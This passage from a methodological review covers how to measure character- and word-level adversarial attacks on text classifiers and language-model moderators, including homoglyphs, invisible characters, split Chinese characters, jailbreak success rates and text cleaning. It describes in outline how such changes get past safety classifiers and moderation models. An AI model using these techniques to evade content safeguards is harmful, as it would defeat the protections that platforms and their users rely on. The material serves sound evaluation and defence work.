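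*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) covers 36 kinds of alteration, including changes to characters and their encoding. GPT-4o's average ratings for preserved meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5, and human annotators found at least 92% of a sample of 300 texts fluent and faithful to the topic. But faithfulness to the topic is a loose standard that even the wrong-year claim would meet. Neither study's agreement figure is for look-alike letters alone.

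Language models can also judge whether typos look natural. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares typos from a program that imitates human typing with cruder random ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the imitated typos in nearly all the languages tested, as people did. Agreeing with people on which program is better, as the model did here, is easier than agreeing with them on individual sentences.

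Odd spelling may affect a model's ratings more than it affects people's. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), people and GPT-5 rated tweets on qualities such as formality and carefulness. GPT-5's ratings differed much more between standard and non-standard spellings than people's did. If its ratings of suspiciousness follow the same pattern, they would overstate how suspicious a typo looks to readers.

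Typos in a text can also change a judge's verdict on matters unrelated to spelling. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* with 3,822 short answers to questions such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. Four language models judged whether each answer favoured one person, the other or neither. The researchers then put typos in about 30% of the longer words and had the models judge again.

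| Judge | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% |

The newer judges were much steadier. Part of GPT-5.4's 1.7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since only the other three models ran on settings that always give the same answer to the same text. But across the kinds of noise in the study, including slang and missing punctuation, judges changed their answer from "neither" to one of the two people far more often than the reverse. Ryu and colleagues think this is because a model must read the whole passage to conclude that the passage favours nobody, whereas a single readable fragment can suggest a preference. Averaging over many texts would not remove this bias.

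Look-alike characters may cause more trouble than typos, since popular models still fail to recognise some of them, according to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*. A model may also replace text it cannot read with a plausible guess. In *BitAbuse*, GPT-4o mini restored a threat to "delete everything I've got about you" as "i will let you know about what you". A judge that made such an error could mark a readable text as changed or miss an attacker's change.

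### Why one number is not enough

No single score can match readers on every criterion, as the typo and the wrong year show. The claim with the typo preserves the meaning better because it is still true, but the claim with the wrong year arouses less suspicion because nothing about it looks odd. A single score must rank one above the other or tie them, so it will be wrong on at least one criterion. Weighting the components differently, or multiplying them as BODEGA does, only changes which criterion determines the ranking.

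Cleaning the text makes a score better at measuring meaning, but it does so by removing the evidence of how legible and how suspicious the text was. If a program restores "dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss" to "Adversarial attacks are harmless", the text gets the same perfect score as an untouched sentence, although a reader would have had to puzzle over the altered version. Legibility and suspicion therefore have to be measured on the text as readers would see it.

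The difference between the scores before and after cleaning does not measure readers' judgements either. Spelling correction raises the score from 0.93 to 1 for both the homoglyph claim and the typo claim, although the homoglyph is invisible to readers and the typo is obvious.

### When attackers optimise the score

A score that agrees with readers on ordinary text may still disagree with them on text that an attacker has chosen for its high score. Suppose an attack program produces ten versions of a text that preserve the meaning equally well, and the score's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The version with the highest score will be overrated by about 0.08 on average (1.54 × 0.05), because it is the one with the largest error in its favour. The expected error grows with the number of versions.

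Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a program can find them repeatedly. A program that looked for the one-character change with the highest chrF would choose the wrong year over the homoglyph. One that used skeletons instead could swap "modern" for "modem" and keep a perfect score.

In the shared task, tuning texts to an automatic score probably weakened the score's agreement with human judgement. Lewoniewski and colleagues accept that BLEURT generally aligns well with human judgement, yet the judges rejected most of the texts that the team had tuned to the BODEGA score. The correlations that Michel and colleagues report for chrF may not hold for sentences that a program has selected for high chrF, because the sentences they studied were not selected that way.

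Better metrics can have the same problem. Seth and colleagues used their legibility model to filter altered words for an attack on a toxicity classifier, and Tonni and colleagues showed that an attack program can use their suspicion scores to produce less suspicious text. Once a model has helped to select the texts, its high scores are not independent evidence of what readers would think. Przybyła and colleagues used human annotators to evaluate their later attack because the automatic measures had matched human judgements so poorly in the shared task.

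## How should a robustness test count successful attacks?

A robustness test measures how easily altered text makes a classifier fail. An attack should count as successful only if it changes the classifier's decision and people agree that the text still means the same thing. Counting every changed decision makes a classifier look weaker than it is. In the 2024 shared task, OpenFact changed the fact-checking classifier's decision every time, but the judges rejected 89% of the sampled texts.

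A better attack might still have fooled the classifier on the rejected texts. An attack program usually stops at the first version that changes the decision, and a longer search might have found one that also kept the meaning. The valid success rate of a single attack is therefore a lower limit on how often someone could fool the classifier.

Some researchers defend the looser count. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, an attack that lowered accuracy more than two older programs did but left the text slightly less similar to the original. The paper recommends it for security tests in fields such as medicine and law, where finding as many weaknesses as possible may matter more than realistic text. Such a test can find cases worth inspecting, but if an alteration reverses a medical statement, a change in the classifier's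 decision is not evidence of a weakness.

### Unfair comparisons

Errors in counting do more harm when they affect one attack or classifier more than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work this out for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI system comply with harmful requests. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

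TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second. On the first, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

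Using a similarity score to decide which altered texts count can distort an attack's measured success rate. If the score accepts texts whose facts have changed and rejects readable texts with look-alike letters, a word-level attack could have a measured success rate of 60% and a homoglyph attack 46%, even though both succeed 50% of the time. A developer would then underestimate the classifier's weakness to character-level changes.

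Comparisons between classifiers carry the same risk. In the paper that introduced BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on GEMMA, a large language model from Google, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on the smaller BERT. This may well be true, but the evidence comes mostly from automatic scores. If people accepted 80% of the altered texts that fooled BERT and only 63% of those that fooled GEMMA, a 27% difference would disappear (1.27 × 0.63 = 0.80).

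An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that compared the best of 392 responses under one method with a single response under another. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

Query limits can have an equally large effect on text classifiers. BERT-ATTACK changed the decision on 90% of partisan news articles in the original BODEGA tests. When Przybyła and colleagues allowed only 50 queries per text in their later study, BERT-ATTACK's success rate on such articles fell to zero. The attack first tests how much each word matters, and the articles averaged 709 words, so it ran out of queries before it could finish.

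### Training against the wrong attacks

Developers can make a classifier more robust by training it on attacked texts with their original labels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried this with BERT on sentences from film reviews. They trained the classifier five times with their own character-level program, Charmer, and five times with a word-level program, TextGrad. The table shows the averages, with Charmer limited to one edit and TextFooler as the word-level test.

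| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Character-level success rate | Word-level success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With character-level attacks | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With word-level attacks | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on word-level attacks raised the success rate of character-level attacks by 3.3 percentage points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that this training made the classifier more vulnerable to character changes, but the five runs varied by about 4.9 points, so the rise could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that word-level training gave no protection against character-level attacks. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 11.5 points.

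Part of that loss may come from altered texts whose meaning had changed. TextGrad's developers reported that 56.5% of its alterations changed the meaning. If a program turns a positive review into a negative one but the review keeps its positive label in the training data, the classifier learns to ignore words that should change its prediction.

The shared task offers some contrary evidence. SINAI's character-level attack fooled the BERT classifier on 97% of fact-checking texts and the RoBERTa classifier, which the organisers had trained on word swaps, on 50%. But the two classifiers differed in other ways, and SINAI's run against RoBERTa may have stopped early.

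### Are character-level attacks too easy to stop?

One reason to give character-level attacks low priority is that a platform can clean or spell-check text before classifying it. *DeBERTa-ConPara*, a recent paper, describes a detector of AI-generated text that was trained on cleaned text. When the texts it classified were not cleaned first, the detector caught only 11% of AI-generated texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with invisible spaces. With cleaning, it caught 97% of both, the same share as for unaltered text.

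Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier with six kinds of alteration. The alterations changed 8.7% of its predictions on average, and cleaning the text reduced this to 3.0%. Cleaning lowered the share from 5.5% to zero for homoglyphs, but only from 12.4% to 7.8% for a heavy mixture of alterations.

These are good reasons to clean the text, but they do not show that cleaning stops character-level attacks in general. Górski and colleagues point out that their program reversed alterations they had made themselves. Their test therefore shows protection against the kinds of change they could generate, not against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

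Defences against typos have failed for this reason. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested one that kept the attack success rate below 1% under its developers' assumptions about attackers. When a single assumption no longer held, the rate rose to 98%.

A defence can also fail against alterations that its training data don't cover. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that screens requests to AI systems for harmful content. An early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered in one way that its training had not covered properly. The released version missed 12.5%, although it differed from the early one in several ways.

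False alarms also rose. On a Russian test set, the model flagged 13.9% of altered harmless requests, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. During development, reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other.

The problem persists with newer language models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on moderating Chinese text. They split characters into their visible parts, such as 加 into 力口, or replaced parts with similar shapes from other scripts. Two annotators who saw 572 altered forms without context recovered the original character 99% of the time, partly because the researchers had kept only forms they judged recoverable.

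On the altered texts, the models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals. The rate at which they missed harmful texts rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the rate at which they wrongly flagged harmless ones rose by 4.7 points. Warning the models about altered characters barely helped. When the alterations used characters from other scripts, the warning raised the share of correct decisions they kept only from 76.2% to 77.6%.

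The alterations made 24.3% of the correct decisions wrong, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because they also corrected some wrong ones. A test that counted only the newly wrong decisions would exaggerate the damage.

Wang and colleagues' results show that a platform cannot rely on the model alone, but they did not test whether a separate cleaning program would help. Models also differ widely. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) filled school maths problems with invisible characters. One DeepSeek model's accuracy fell only from 94% to 89%, while a Qwen model's fell from 96% to 58%. Within a model family, larger models coped better. Telling the Qwen model to remove the extra characters raised its accuracy to 73%, a much bigger gain than the warning produced in the moderation test.

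Because text is easy to clean, it makes sense to test a classifier together with its cleaning program rather than leave out character-level attacks. Researchers should report results with and without cleaning. The results with cleaning describe the system that people use, and those without it show how much that system depends on cleaning.

### What to ask people, and what to show them

Meaning, the correct label, legibility and suspicion are separate questions, and they need different displays.

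To judge meaning, a person has to see the original and altered texts side by side. Highlighting the differences helps, since a change from 1990 to 1991 is easy to miss in a long text. The person should judge whether the two texts make the same claims, not how similar they are. Character-level changes need this check too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a case in which one changed character turned a word into another, and an image generator drew a different object.

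People judging the label should see only the altered text, except that in fact-checking they also need the evidence. They should choose from the same labels as the classifier. Other people should label the originals, because people mislabel some unaltered texts too.

To test legibility and suspicion, researchers also need to show people the altered text alone, without highlighting. They can measure legibility by asking people to type the words they read, or by timing their reading. People who have seen the highlighted version know the text has been altered, so different people should judge meaning and suspicion, or the same people should answer all the suspicion questions first. The instructions should be the same for every attack, because raters' answers change when they are told how common alterations are.

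*Occluded Oculus* (2026) notes that look-alike characters can become visible in some fonts and software. Researchers should therefore record the font, device and browser, and save an image of what the raters saw. Showing everyone the same image would remove differences between screens, but a second test on people's own devices would be closer to ordinary reading.

The raters should not come from the teams whose attacks they judge, as half of them did in the shared task. They also should not know which program produced a text. Each text needs at least two independent ratings.

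The sample should include failed attacks, even though they count as zero in the valid success rate. Judging only successes favours a program that fools the classifier only on easy texts, where small changes are enough.

Unaltered texts show how often raters find a fault where there is none. A few texts whose meaning the researchers have deliberately changed can show the opposite error. The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues then gives a corrected estimate:

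α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose raters accept 90% of texts known to keep their meaning and 20% of texts known to have changed it. If they accept 30% of an attack's texts, the corrected share that keep their meaning is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 14%, less than half of the observed 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each attack and system. For altered text, this means using control texts with the same kinds of change as the attack's texts.

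### How certain is 99 out of 100?

A percentage from a small sample needs a confidence interval, a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the result. The simplest formula gives 97% to 101% for 99 texts out of 100, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval works better near 0% and 100%. For a share p of n texts, its 95% limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

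MMU_NLP had 96 of 100 texts accepted, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 90.2% to 98.4%. SINAI had 99 of 100 accepted, which gives an interval of 94.6% to 99.8%. If the two attacks preserved meaning equally well, a difference of at least three texts would still occur about 37% of the time. Researchers would need about 420 texts from each team to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 96% and 99%.

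Treating repeated uses of the same texts as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Wang and colleagues made 176,916 comparisons from only 980 source texts. They found that 75.7% of correct decisions survived, with an interval of 74.0% to 77.4%, which they calculated by resampling whole source texts with all their versions. Treating every comparison as independent would have given an interval of only about 0.2 points either side of the estimate.

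A robustness test should also report agreement between raters, because low agreement can mean that the question is unclear. Two annotators checked the correct labels for the same 980 texts, and their kappa was only 0.33 before they settled their differences. If people disagree this much about a text's label, a change in the classifier's decision is weak evidence of a mistake.

### A recent example with two questions

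Two linguists, one a native English speaker and the other with certified proficiency, evaluated TREPAT, a later attack by Przybyła and colleagues. They judged meaning and naturalness separately in a random 20% of the cases where both TREPAT and its best rival had succeeded. This gave 350 comparisons: 165 for propaganda, 100 for fact-checking, 41 for rumours and 44 for news.

The two altered versions appeared in random order beside the original, with the changes highlighted. Naturalness included whether a text looked authentic rather than manipulated. The table shows how often the linguists chose TREPAT when they had a preference.

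| Domain | TREPAT better preserved the meaning | TREPAT more natural |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 69% | 52% |
| News | 75% | 59% |

The preference for TREPAT on meaning is fairly reliable in every domain, although the rumour and news samples are small. Even if all 44 news comparisons counted, the interval would run from 61% to 85%. None of the naturalness results is clearly different from 50%.

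It was worth asking two questions because the answers can conflict. In one example, the original claim described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as "an american 1986 film". TREPAT changed this to "an american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but keeps the year. BERT-ATTACK produced "an american 1987 film", which reads well but gives the wrong year.

Both linguists judged a random quarter of the cases. When both had a clear preference, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. With two options in random order, they would agree about half the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.50 for meaning and 0.26 for naturalness. These figures are based on at most 88 cases, and the agreement on naturalness may be little better than chance. Highlighting may have made naturalness harder to judge, since it showed the linguists which words to suspect.

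The percentages leave out the answers "both" and "neither", although a robustness test should count how often raters answered "neither" for meaning. The original claim "sleipnir has eight legs", about a horse in Norse myth, became "sleipnir has eight hooves!" under TREPAT and "sleipnir has six legs" under BERT-ATTACK. A rater can easily prefer the first without accepting it as the same claim. With a yes-or-no question about each version, the researchers could have calculated valid success rates. The sample also contained only successful attacks, so it provides no evidence about the texts on which either program failed.

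### What to report

A robustness test should report five figures for each attack. The table's last column shows the shared task's findings on MMU_NLP's homoglyph attack against RoBERTa in fact-checking.

| Figure | How to obtain it | MMU_NLP |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of all attacked texts on which the decision changed | 0.68 |
| Meaning preserved | Raters compare each successful text with its original | 96% (90% to 98%) |
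| Legibility | Other raters read the altered text alone | Not measured |
| Suspicion | Raters see altered and unaltered texts one at a time | Not measured |
| Valid success rate | Share of all attacked texts that changed the decision and kept their meaning | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.67) |

The interval for the valid success rate covers only the uncertainty from judging a sample of 100 texts. Each figure should come with the number of texts, the agreement between raters and the query limit. Automatic similarity scores can appear beside these figures but should not be used to decide which attacks count as successful.

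Researchers should report the figures separately for each type of change, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a classifier's valid success rate is 0.65 for homoglyphs and 0.11 for swapped words, the average of 0.38 describes neither attack, and an attacker can choose the homoglyphs. A useful overall figure is the share of texts on which at least one tested attack was both valid and successful, reported with the total number of attempts.

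A robustness test should also report results separately for each domain, since one changed word can reverse a factual claim but may hardly affect a long article. The form of the input can matter as much. Wang and colleagues found that characters from other scripts did more damage than split characters when the models were given text, but split characters did slightly more damage when the models were given images of the same text.
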